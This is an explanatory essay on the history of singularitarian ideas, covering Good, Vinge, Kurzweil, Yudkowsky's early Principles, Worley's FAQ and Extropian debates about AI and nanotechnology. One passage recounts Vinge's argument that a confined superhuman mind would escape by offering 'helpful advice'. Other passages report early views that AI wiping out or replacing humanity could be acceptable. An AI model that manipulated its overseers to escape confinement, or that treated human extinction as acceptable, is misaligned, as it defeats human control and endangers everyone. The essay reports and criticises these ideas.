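# Hope and fear among advocates of the technological singularity

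## What is the singularity, and who is a singularitarian?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and human models can no longer predict history. Some authors use the word more loosely, for very fast technological change. Most versions of the idea lead to superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves aside machines that excel in a single domain and concentrates on general superintelligence. He also excludes the scientific community because, although it can do much that no single person can, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

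People who expect the singularity have long disagreed about what it will bring. Some look forward to the end of disease, poverty and death. Others see an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Many hold both expectations, and did so before the idea had its present name. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, records that in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) told an audience at IBM that once machines design better machines, the result may be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. He advised giving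 them the aim of serving human beings.

### The intelligence explosion

Good made his best-known statement six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of it is a theory of how brains store and recall meaning, and the argument that made it famous takes only a few lines.

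Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design still better ones, and the process would repeat, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

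The argument relies heavily on its definition of the machine. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines, so that step needs no further evidence. It is still unknown whether anyone can build the first such machine, and whether each improvement would enable enough further ones to keep the process going. Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't.

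Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the central figure among the first singularitarians, later compared a runaway to a nuclear chain reaction (Yudkowsky, 2007). He wrote that it requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers *k* others, a single initial improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and only physical limits stop the rise. Yudkowsky (2007) gives no evidence for the actual value of *k*.

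### Vinge's singularity and Kurzweil's

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of singularity forecasts. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. A colleague reported that he thought accelerating technology was approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

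Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word its narrower meaning. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, suggests that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge the creation of superhuman intelligence was the essence of the matter, and without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He listed four ways in which such intelligence might come about:

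- computers might become superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence;
- people might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves;
- biologists might improve the human brain.

Vernor Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, so a singularity in his sense does not require artificial intelligence. He also said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

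Vinge expected a break in history by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions on living animals, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that could run such trials much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. But he did not think speed alone would account for the gap. A dog's mind running very fast would probably never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living", and Vinge suspected that the most important superhuman minds would likewise differ from ours in more than speed.

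The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word popular in a broader sense. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In this sense, the singularity is a period rather than a point in time, and is defined by the pace of change. Kurzweil bases it on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology, like biological evolution, grows exponentially. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the twenty-first century brings 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, close to his own figure of about twenty thousand. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he predicts an AI that can do everything a human can in 2029 and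 the singularity itself in 2045.

An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so Kurzweil's curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil grants that growth rates will stay finite, but he writes that they will be so extreme that they appear to rupture history, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves.

### Three schools, and the futures they allow

By 2007 these meanings were so mixed up that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. A person's school is closely related to the futures they can imagine.

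Kurzweil is the leading advocate of the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that each advance in technology speeds up the next, while people expect only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions, including AI, with fair precision. On this view, the future continues the trends of the past at a faster pace. In Kurzweil's version, people merge with their machines until no distinction between the two remains. It is hard to picture machines wiping out humanity in such a world, and anyone who thinks technology has so far done more good than harm has some reason to expect that to continue.

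Vinge represents the *event horizon* view, named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no outside observer can see. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future will be absolutely unpredictable, because people cannot predict what a superhuman mind will do, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. Taken strictly, the strong claim rules out both confident hope and confident fear. Vinge himself imagined both human extinction and something close to immortality, and he judged the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". However, a player who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict losing to it, and a person can fear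 a superhuman mind for that reason alone.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop accelerates, running at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit. This view implies that extreme outcomes are likely. If one machine quickly pulls far ahead of everyone, its goals may determine everyone's future, and people may not get a second chance to choose those goals. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, argues that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

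Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is predicting the behaviour of minds that are unpredictable on the event horizon view. They are also assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. Kurzweil does much the same when he forecasts that machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the schools into "Singularity paste", though he sometimes did so too. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, treats "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's explosion and cites both Vinge and Kurzweil for it.

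### Transhumanists and Extropians

Many early enthusiasts came to the singularity through transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of their minds. The philosopher Max More defined it in 1990. In his glossary, More (2001) describes transhumanism as philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form "by means of science and technology, guided by life-promoting values". Transhumanists are interested in drugs that sharpen thought, in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and in uploading (transferring a personality from a brain to a computer), but they do not necessarily expect a sudden break in history.

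The first singularitarians came from the Extropians, a libertarian transhumanist circle of the late 1980s and 1990s whose leading figure was More. The group took its name from "extropy", a word from 1988 for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians packed into a flat in Culver City, California, who celebrated boundless growth and had no patience with "doomy stuff about finite resources". But the Extropians also recognized that optimism can go too far. *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of an Extropian glossary, lists "disasterbation" for idle fantasies about catastrophe, but also "rapture of the future" for the naive belief that technology will solve every problem.

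### How "singularitarian" changed its meaning

An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991. According to *Lexicon of Terms*, he meant someone who believes in the concept of a singularity, a definition that required no other commitment.

Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who would act on the idea of the singularity. He had already tried to separate the idea from the group around it. *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996) quotes him on the Extropians' mailing list as saying that he and his allies were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". By his own account on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, he asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word "singularitarian" when he decided to build a movement, and Plus agreed. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then defined a singularitarian as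 someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. Yudkowsky roughly rated helping when a chance turns up as 25 percent commitment, looking for chances as 50 percent, and planning and creating them as 80 percent.

Under Yudkowsky's definition, singularitarians had to want a singularity for everyone, so a person who hoped to become superhuman alone and leave others behind did not qualify. But a singularitarian could expect the singularity to exterminate humanity "and go on to better things", as long as that person expected to die along with everyone else.

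The word caught on quickly among the Extropians, and by December 2001 More counted it among the "obvious" terms missing from his glossary. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil broadened its meaning again to include anyone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", which could be a worried reader as well as an activist. Others have since used the word for anyone who predicts a singularity, which is roughly Mark Plus's original meaning. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, he suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

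### Forecast, value and action

The shifting definitions mix a forecast (will it happen?), a value judgement (will it be good?) and a decision (should people hurry, wait or stop?). Answering one question does not settle the others. Kurzweil recalls that at a 2003 conference, it was mainly he and the computer scientist Bill Joy who took exponential change into account, but the two disagreed about what it meant. In a 2000 essay, Joy had asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

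The forecast was uncertain even among people who took the idea seriously. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, where most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion, in which case the singularity might never come. The science journalist John Horgan rejects the idea. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he counts Yudkowsky among the smart people who believe things that Horgan finds "preposterous".

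Together the possible answers give at least six positions.

| Position | Will it happen? | Will it be good? | What should people do? | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope and hurry | Yes, if people build it | Quite possibly the best future available | Bring it about | Yudkowsky in 2000 |
| Hope and caution | A substantial chance this century | Yes, if people keep control | Secure control first | Muehlhauser and Salamon in 2012 |
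| Fear and hurry | More likely than not | Yes, if the machine is docile | Build it early, because survival depends on it | Good in 1965 |
| Fear and halt | Yes, unless people stop | Probably not | Give up the dangerous research | Joy in 2000 |
| Acceptance of human replacement | Yes | Yes, even if machines take our place | Let the successors come | Hans Moravec in 1988 |
| Disbelief | No | The question does not arise | Attend to other problems | Horgan |

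Moravec, a roboticist, called the coming machines humanity's "mind children" and was content to see them inherit the world. Joy wanted to prevent the outcome Moravec welcomed, so Moravec's row shows why the word "good" needs care. Good's row also needs a qualification, because in his opening sentence he warns about what may happen to humanity without the machine. He expresses worry about the machine itself only by adding the condition that it be docile.

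Vinge does not fit neatly into the table. He both feared the singularity and hoped for it, but he thought that if it was possible, competition made it unstoppable, because any country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. There was therefore little point in asking whether to halt. He thought people could still influence the conditions under which the singularity began, though he admitted that it might not be clear which conditions to aim for.

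## What future did the first singularitarians describe?

The first singularitarians described the future they wanted in two main documents. Yudkowsky dated *The Singularitarian Principles* 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001. Worley's undated *Singularitarian FAQ* answers common questions from readers who already know transhumanist ideas. Both men hoped for something close to utopia but thought the attempt might kill everyone.

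### The nine principles

Yudkowsky first tried to write principles so exact that they would hold even for a singularitarian AI. Most needed so many qualifications that they "ceased to be interesting". He made the remaining four the definition of a singularitarian. He added five more to describe typical singularitarians, but people could reject any of those five and still call themselves singularitarians.

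| Principle | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | What a person believes the event will be like, which can vary widely |
| Activism | Definitional | Working to bring the event about, and not merely expecting it |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | Treating the event as natural and technological, not mystical |
| Globalism | Definitional | Wanting a singularity for everyone and sharing humanity's fate |
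| Apotheosis | Descriptive | Hoping that every human can grow without limit |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | Seeing the singularity as a goal for all of humanity |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Respecting intelligence, and expecting greater minds to understand more |
| Independence | Descriptive | Pursuing the goal without needing leaders or permission |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Refusing to suppress other people's technologies |

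In describing the principle of Singularity, Yudkowsky lists several futures that a singularitarian might expect. In the mildest, very fast economic growth ends poverty and hunger. In another, the planet becomes a mass of tiny computers, and every human lives on inside it in a private paradise. In a third, every human becomes a godlike being with a network of universes. Other singularitarians take the event horizon view and decline to predict anything.

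Yudkowsky argued that which of these futures a person imagines should make little difference to what they do now, since all of them call for roughly the same work. That is plausible only because none of them is bad. Someone who expects extinction has a reason to stop the work. Extinction appears in the document only later, under other principles.

### How many people shared these views?

The movement was small and self-selected. In April 1999, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. It was an offshoot of the Extropians' list, and Yudkowsky approved each member himself. Its charter ruled out discussion of ethics and of "whether a future is desirable in principle", and directed anyone who wanted to argue about these back to the Extropians' list. The members' agreement that the singularity was worth having is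 therefore weak evidence that the idea had survived criticism.

The charter also advised members to get at least 80 percent support in a vote before writing that "Singularitarians think" something. Yudkowsky says that the Principles express majority opinions, but he cites no vote. Worley describes them as only Yudkowsky's ideas of how singularitarians should be. When an Extropian joked in September 2000 that believers in the singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky replied that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over anyone. A month later, he reread the Principles and admitted that they needed revision, and he eventually dismissed everything he had written up to 2002 as "completely obsolete". The two documents are good evidence of what a few leading members hoped and feared around 2000, but much weaker evidence of how many others agreed.

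### Apotheosis

Yudkowsky used the word "apotheosis", which means raising a human to the rank of a god, for the best future the singularity might bring. He also called this future "the true Utopia". He meant that every human being would keep growing in mind, intelligence and strength of personality forever, not that they would live in comfort or endless pleasure. They might go on to adventures that nobody can yet conceive.

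In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky accepted that this future may be unattainable. Superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity, and people might have no value under their goals. In that case, he wrote, "we get broken up into spare atoms." He added that the superintelligences might be right to do this. If so, humans who became intelligent enough to understand the issue would agree and choose to die.

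This step follows from his view of morality at the time. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical. In the Principles he still thought this "probably true", though he no longer claimed to know whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. If greater intelligence brings greater moral insight, a superintelligence that destroys humanity may have a good reason humans cannot see. Yudkowsky refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the ultimate good, and would choose Apotheosis for its own sake only if no objective good existed. By 2004, he considered his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

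His hope also came from anger at the world as it was. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year, and that he could accept the reality of child abuse, poverty, torture and old age because he was working to end all of them permanently. He added that this was not a promise. But a person who believes that one project might end every evil has a strong motive to work on it even when the chance of success is modest, and to see each day of delay as harmful.

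### Globalism and the "Shiva-Singularity"

Under the principle of globalism, singularitarians must want a singularity for everyone. Yudkowsky explained this by comparing the word "singularitarian" with "libertarian". A libertarian may have selfish reasons for wanting liberty, but must want it for society as a whole. Likewise, a singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood" so long as godhood was open to everyone else. He called someone who wanted only a private singularity a "posthumanist".

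Yudkowsky doubted that a private singularity was possible. He thought the forces involved would be so much larger than the differences between people that they would affect all humans alike. A Friendly AI might respect individual choices, but if so it would respect everyone's. He still allowed singularitarians to believe that the first group to build an AI would control the universe, as long as they were willing to let a fellow singularitarian build one first. The principle covers who takes part in the future but not whether that future is good.

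The darkest case is the "Shiva-Singularity", which Yudkowsky named after the Hindu god associated with destruction and discussed under the principle of Solidarity. In this hypothetical, we somehow know that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including singularitarians. He thought this "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He ranked this future far below Apotheosis, and he thought that facing such a possibility openly makes it somewhat less frightening.

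The argument depends on the assumptions that we must sooner or later build either a superintelligence or a weapon that destroys us, and that the superintelligence would be a better successor. Even if we grant both, the comparison with old age is weak, because people who die of old age can leave behind children and a living culture, and an exterminated species can't. Only the comparison with a war that kills everyone is between two extinctions.

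The passage is consistent with Yudkowsky's other statements. In January 1999, when a correspondent suggested that a sane AI would threaten humanity because human cultures are insane, Yudkowsky answered that if things were really that bad, he would side with the AIs. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defines failure as an event that sterilizes the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system, making a singularity permanently impossible. Read literally, this definition does not count human extinction as failure if a superintelligence survives. But Yudkowsky added that most singularitarians wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that a war with billions of deaths would probably be at least a partial failure.

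The Principles later carried a large "obsolete" warning. A commenter in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* wrote that the ostensible reason was a few sentences that support the singularity without requiring it to be friendly. The commenter admired Yudkowsky's early work and complained that he had withdrawn much of it.

### Worley's near-utopia and its dates

Worley admitted that nobody knew what life after the singularity would be like, but he expected "general enlightenment" and an end to pain and suffering, with people free to live forever or to die when they felt like it. He thought this would be about as close to utopia as possible, and he gave it as a main reason singularitarians wanted the singularity.

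Worley defined the singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast. In his example, an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves onto it. It then needs only half as long to design the next one, which is twice as fast again. If the first design takes a year, the whole series takes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two. Unlike Kurzweil's curve, Worley's therefore goes to infinity, and does so within two years. This works only if each design is no harder than the last, the AI gets each new chip immediately, and chip speed has no physical limit. Worley expected nanotechnology to help, but he did not argue for the other conditions.

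According to Worley, singularitarians' predictions all fell between the present and about 2030. According to the boldest, existing hardware was sufficient and only the software was missing. The earliest dates predicted for a "hard take-off", a very sudden rise to superintelligence, were between 2005 and 2010. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set a target of creating a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that more destructive technologies would otherwise arrive first.

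Worley also reported that most singularitarians believed that if no singularity had happened by 2030, an existential disaster had probably prevented it, forever or for a very long time.

The strength of this inference depends on how likely the singularity was without a disaster. Suppose someone gives disaster before 2030 a 30 percent chance, and thinks that without a disaster the singularity is 95 percent certain by then. If 2030 passes without a singularity, the chance that a disaster is to blame rises to about 90 percent. If the singularity was only 50 percent likely without a disaster, that chance is 46 percent, and a forecasting error is the more likely explanation. Someone living in a working civilization in 2031 could probably rule out the disaster anyway. Worley himself suggested a harmless reason for delay, which was that humans might not be smart enough to write the AI. In that case,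 he thought computers could find it by 2040 at the latest through a brute-force search of possible programs.

Another weakness of the Extropians' predictions was that the date kept moving back. In *Extropianism*, a web page about the movement, Robert Munafo (2025) recalls that in the late 1990s they expected the singularity around 2027, an average of several predictions. One came from a formula for world population, 200 billion divided by (2027 minus the year), which becomes infinite in 2027. By 2014 the expected date had moved to about 2045. Munafo notes that the predictions were consistently about thirty years ahead, and that Extropians took the agreement among them as a sign that a real change was approaching. But if the date moves back as fast as time passes, this agreement is little evidence of when anything will happen.

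### "As soon as possible and as safely as possible"

Worley's worst case was the end of all computation in the universe, which he thought very unlikely. He worried more about the end of all intelligence, which could happen if self-copying nanomachines consumed everything, or if a stupid AI told to love its creator turned the universe into copies of that person. Worley thought any serious project would easily avoid such accidents. He was more afraid of an "evil AI" that would seize all matter for its own use. In Yudkowsky's "spare atoms" scenario, the superintelligence does not have to be evil, because one that was merely indifferent to people could use their atoms for something else.

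Worley considered the chance of failure high at the time, because nobody had experience in building a general intelligence, let alone a Friendly AI. He expected this chance to fall significantly within a few years. He saw no conflict in wanting the singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", because he thought the research that brought it closer also made it safer. He believed that delay would only lead to more deaths.

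The argument depends on safety research keeping up with progress in capability. If making a machine intelligent is easier than making it friendly, research can bring the singularity closer while the danger stays high. Researchers then have to choose between speed and safety. Worley gave no reason to think that Friendly AI would be ready first.

He told frightened readers that some of them were suffering from mild "future shock", which would pass. He asked those with honest concerns to help develop safe versions of AI and nanotechnology rather than block the work. If they succeeded, he said, they could carry on living much as before while other people transcended.

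### Extropian optimism and a dissenter

The Extropians had made optimism a principle before Yudkowsky wrote his own principles. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) lists "Dynamic Optimism" among five principles and tells Extropians to dismiss gloom and defeatism, and to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking. He also attacks environmentalists who hallucinate catastrophe and make "irresponsible doomsday predictions". Munafo sees the whole movement as a response to the doomsayers of the 1960s and 1970s, who expected mass starvation and failed to foresee how technology would improve.

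More contrasted optimism with faith, which he defined as confidence that God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve our problems. In the next version, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) renamed the principle "Practical Optimism", and he later explained that he wanted to stress doing over hoping. This optimism did not require a singularity. In 1996 More attributed the expectation of one only to "some of us", and the corresponding passage of 1998 does not mention it. He also rejected static utopias in favour of an "extropia", an open society in which people try out different ways of living. Yudkowsky's Apotheosis is closer to this than the word "Utopia" suggests, since it too consists of endless growth. In *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher whom Worley names beside Yudkowsky, calls the Extropians' utopian vision "sketchy".

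Contributors to the Extropians' list could make arguments that the singularitarians' charter excluded. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues debated Vinge's idea with Vinge himself, including whether humans could understand posthumans (*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). Eugene Leitl, another contributor, doubted that humans would survive. In a 1999 exchange, he described the singularity as a time that might become too interesting "for monkeys to survive". Yudkowsky replied that, if all went to plan, it would be over before anyone had time to panic.

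They argued again in April 2001, eleven days after Yudkowsky revised the Principles. Leitl called building a powerful AI a "monumentally bad idea" and compared it to letting children play football on a minefield. He wanted people to wait until they were ready, and explained the next day that this meant making humanity less vulnerable first. He argued that hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, which left a growing amount of computing power unused. If someone used artificial evolution to breed an AI that could exploit this power, and it escaped into the network, he thought humans would soon lose control and might die as a side effect of its growth.

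Leitl hoped that people could upload themselves and become as capable as the AIs, but he thought uploading was much harder than AI and would take longer. He also feared that the first uploaded people might grow impatient with everyone else. Like the singularitarians, he expected a posthuman future, and he wanted to slow down because he took that prospect seriously.

In his reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky compared two policies. Under the first, people accept a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the second, they try to avoid all risk, with a 1 percent chance of success. If they fail, for example because rogue groups build the technology in secret, the risk is 60 percent. The second policy's total risk is therefore 59.4 percent (0.99 × 60), almost three times that of the first. Yudkowsky thought that people who could not bear any existential risk would choose the second policy anyway.

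The numbers were illustrative, and the result depends on the assumed 1 percent chance that waiting would remove the risk. If that chance were above two-thirds and the other figures stayed the same, waiting would be the safer policy. Leitl did not estimate the chance, and Yudkowsky refused to slow down until someone explained in detail why doing so would reduce the danger.

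## Why did danger make early participants want to hurry?

Yudkowsky and Leitl agreed that new technology might kill everyone, but Leitl wanted people to wait and Yudkowsky wanted them to go faster. Yudkowsky's response makes more sense if humanity already faces other dangers that a superintelligence could remove. Worrying more about the future made people who believed this want a superintelligence sooner.

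### Good's claim about survival

Good began his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." As a writer for Gizmodo points out, people who quote Good on the intelligence explosion almost always leave this sentence out.

Good's word "early" makes sense only if something might destroy humanity before the machine arrives, because humanity could survive a long wait for a machine that was merely useful. He did not say in his opening what that threat was. Nuclear war was an obvious candidate three years after the Cuban missile crisis, but this is a guess at his reasons.

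In 1959 Good had already recognized that such machines might exterminate humanity, so his claim about survival implies that going without them is the greater risk. He put no figure on either risk when making that claim, and he later reversed his view.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

Vinge's 1993 essay gave people who wanted to hurry an argument that stopping was impossible. He thought every advance in automation brought such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that the work would continue even if every government in the world were in "deadly fear" of the result. Vinge himself did not urge anyone to hurry, and he admitted that, for all his "rampant technological optimism", he would sometimes rather watch the singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty.

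Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind under control. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that such minds could be used safely by either confining them physically and examining what they produced, or building rules into them. Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being held prisoner in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years while the masters spent five minutes reading a message. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that also led to escape.

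People who confined a faster mind could stay safe by ignoring all its advice, but then they would have no reason to keep it. If they followed only advice they fully understood, they would lose much of the benefit of its speed. Vinge objected to rules because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

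Vinge therefore relied on competition in his arguments against both bans and rules. Both arguments would be weaker if the main competitors could agree to hold back and check that the others were doing the same. Vinge did not consider this possibility, though he did consider that every government might be afraid.

Vinge then asked how bad a singularity could be if people could neither prevent nor confine it. He thought extinction was possible but might not be the scariest outcome. He drew an analogy with the way humans treat animals. Superhuman minds might still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, for example to process signals inside a larger mind. Some of these would be more like whales than people. Others might seem very human but be so single-mindedly dedicated to their tasks that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. These minds might be the closest thing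 to humans left. Vinge recalled a more hopeful rule from Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He called it wonderful but said most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

Vinge thought people could still influence the conditions under which the singularity would begin. He wanted researchers to take amplifying human intelligence as seriously as AI, without neglecting AI. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing decision-making software that users could guide as well as consult. He thought the internet, as a combination of people and machines, might lead to the singularity before anything else. If the singularity came through amplified human intelligence, people would at least take part in the change.

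Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he could not show it. One reviewer pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. He was sure only that people should consider amplification and that it might give them more options.

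If the singularity is inevitable, hastening it is safer only if something worse might otherwise come first. For Yudkowsky, that threat was molecular nanotechnology.

### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Molecular nanotechnology is the projected ability to build objects atom by atom. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) has chapters on the abundance, healing and long life that the technology might bring. The next part, "Dangers and Hopes", begins with a chapter called "Engines of Destruction".

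The best-known danger, usually called "gray goo", comes from tiny machines that copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later work on such devices, reproduces Drexler's warning about artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything. They might spread like pollen, multiply faster than real bacteria and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days.

Drexler argued that the benefits of technology and the pressure of competition drive people forward, and that a faster pace makes a fatal error more likely, according to Foresight International's review of his book, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*. He thought nobody could slow the pace, so he wanted people to get better at foreseeing dangers so they could steer technology in safer directions.

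He co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare people for a technology that he considered both promising and dangerous. The institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a book chapter about nanotechnology, also describes both promise and danger. It says that molecular manufacturing makes a mid-twenty-first century of poverty or choking pollution very unlikely, but that people could also use it to build weapons that would devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war.

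Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland explained how such a war might start in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a Foresight conference in the late 1990s. He wrote that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate between the great powers, and he expected self-copying factories to end it. A country with such factories could double its arsenal repeatedly at little cost, so each rival would want to start building first. New weapons might disable nuclear ones. As forces came into close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have an advantage. Countries would also make more at home and trade less, which would give them less interest in a stable world. Gubrud thought even an all-out national effort would put a country only a few years ahead.

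He proposed an integrated international security system, and recognized that arms control and inspections on the necessary scale would take unprecedented cooperation. He did not propose AI as a solution, and he wrote that weapons production fully automated by advanced AI would destabilize the world in the same way as self-copying factories. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI built before nanotechnology because they fear a nanotechnology war. A race to build AI might start a similar war before any superintelligence existed to prevent it.

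### The case for AI before nanotechnology

In *Raised in Technophilia*, a later essay about his youth, Yudkowsky recalls how he came to fear nanotechnology. In 1997 or 1998, fellow enthusiasts were arguing that nanotechnological weapons would be easy to defend against, and some spoke of unassailable diamond walls. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out.

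Yudkowsky set out his response in the Principles, mainly under Solidarity and Nonsuppression. If we add the figure for daily deaths from his discussion of Apotheosis, the argument has six steps:

1. Nanotechnology will inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet.
2. Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. People can only choose which comes first.
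3. An intelligence can have a conscience, and people can at least rely on it not to destroy blindly.
4. If Western democracies ban or slow nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists will develop it instead.
5. Delay costs lives, because about 150,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to save them.
6. People should therefore develop AI as fast as possible, so that it arrives before nanotechnological weapons.

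Yudkowsky and his critics had already argued on the Extropians' mailing list about bans. Edwin Evans, a contributor, suggested that governments might ban the machines needed for nanotechnology. He thought a ban could work because development takes a lot of money and organization. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* that Iraq might then get the technology instead of the United States. He also warned that politicians who learned to fear nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI and every other advanced technology.

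Some transhumanists wanted the opposite: to speed up technologies that enhance humans, and to monitor AI and curb it if necessary. Yudkowsky feared that the two camps would sabotage each other until runaway nanotechnology or an insane superintelligence killed them all. In the Principles he compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting against the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He concluded that nobody should try to suppress a technology unless its developers attacked first.

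Yudkowsky applied this rule less strictly once a technology existed. He had said that if Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, succeeded, it should conquer the world immediately to keep anyone else from getting the technology. A contributor whose employer designed computer chips objected to such "control freaks" and thought it absurd to expect nanotechnological death machines within days of a breakthrough, because software was so far behind hardware. Yudkowsky replied the next day that whoever got nanotechnology first had a responsibility to stop it from spreading "by any means necessary". He added that he feared nanotechnology less the faster it developed, presumably because a fast leader could act before its rivals caught up. He mainly wanted AI, which he thought would make global surveillance unnecessary.

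In the Principles, Yudkowsky reconciled these views by saying that people may suppress the spread of a dangerous technology, as with nuclear weapons, but not its development. The two differ little in practice, because the first country to build a weapon also suppresses development when it stops a second country from building one.

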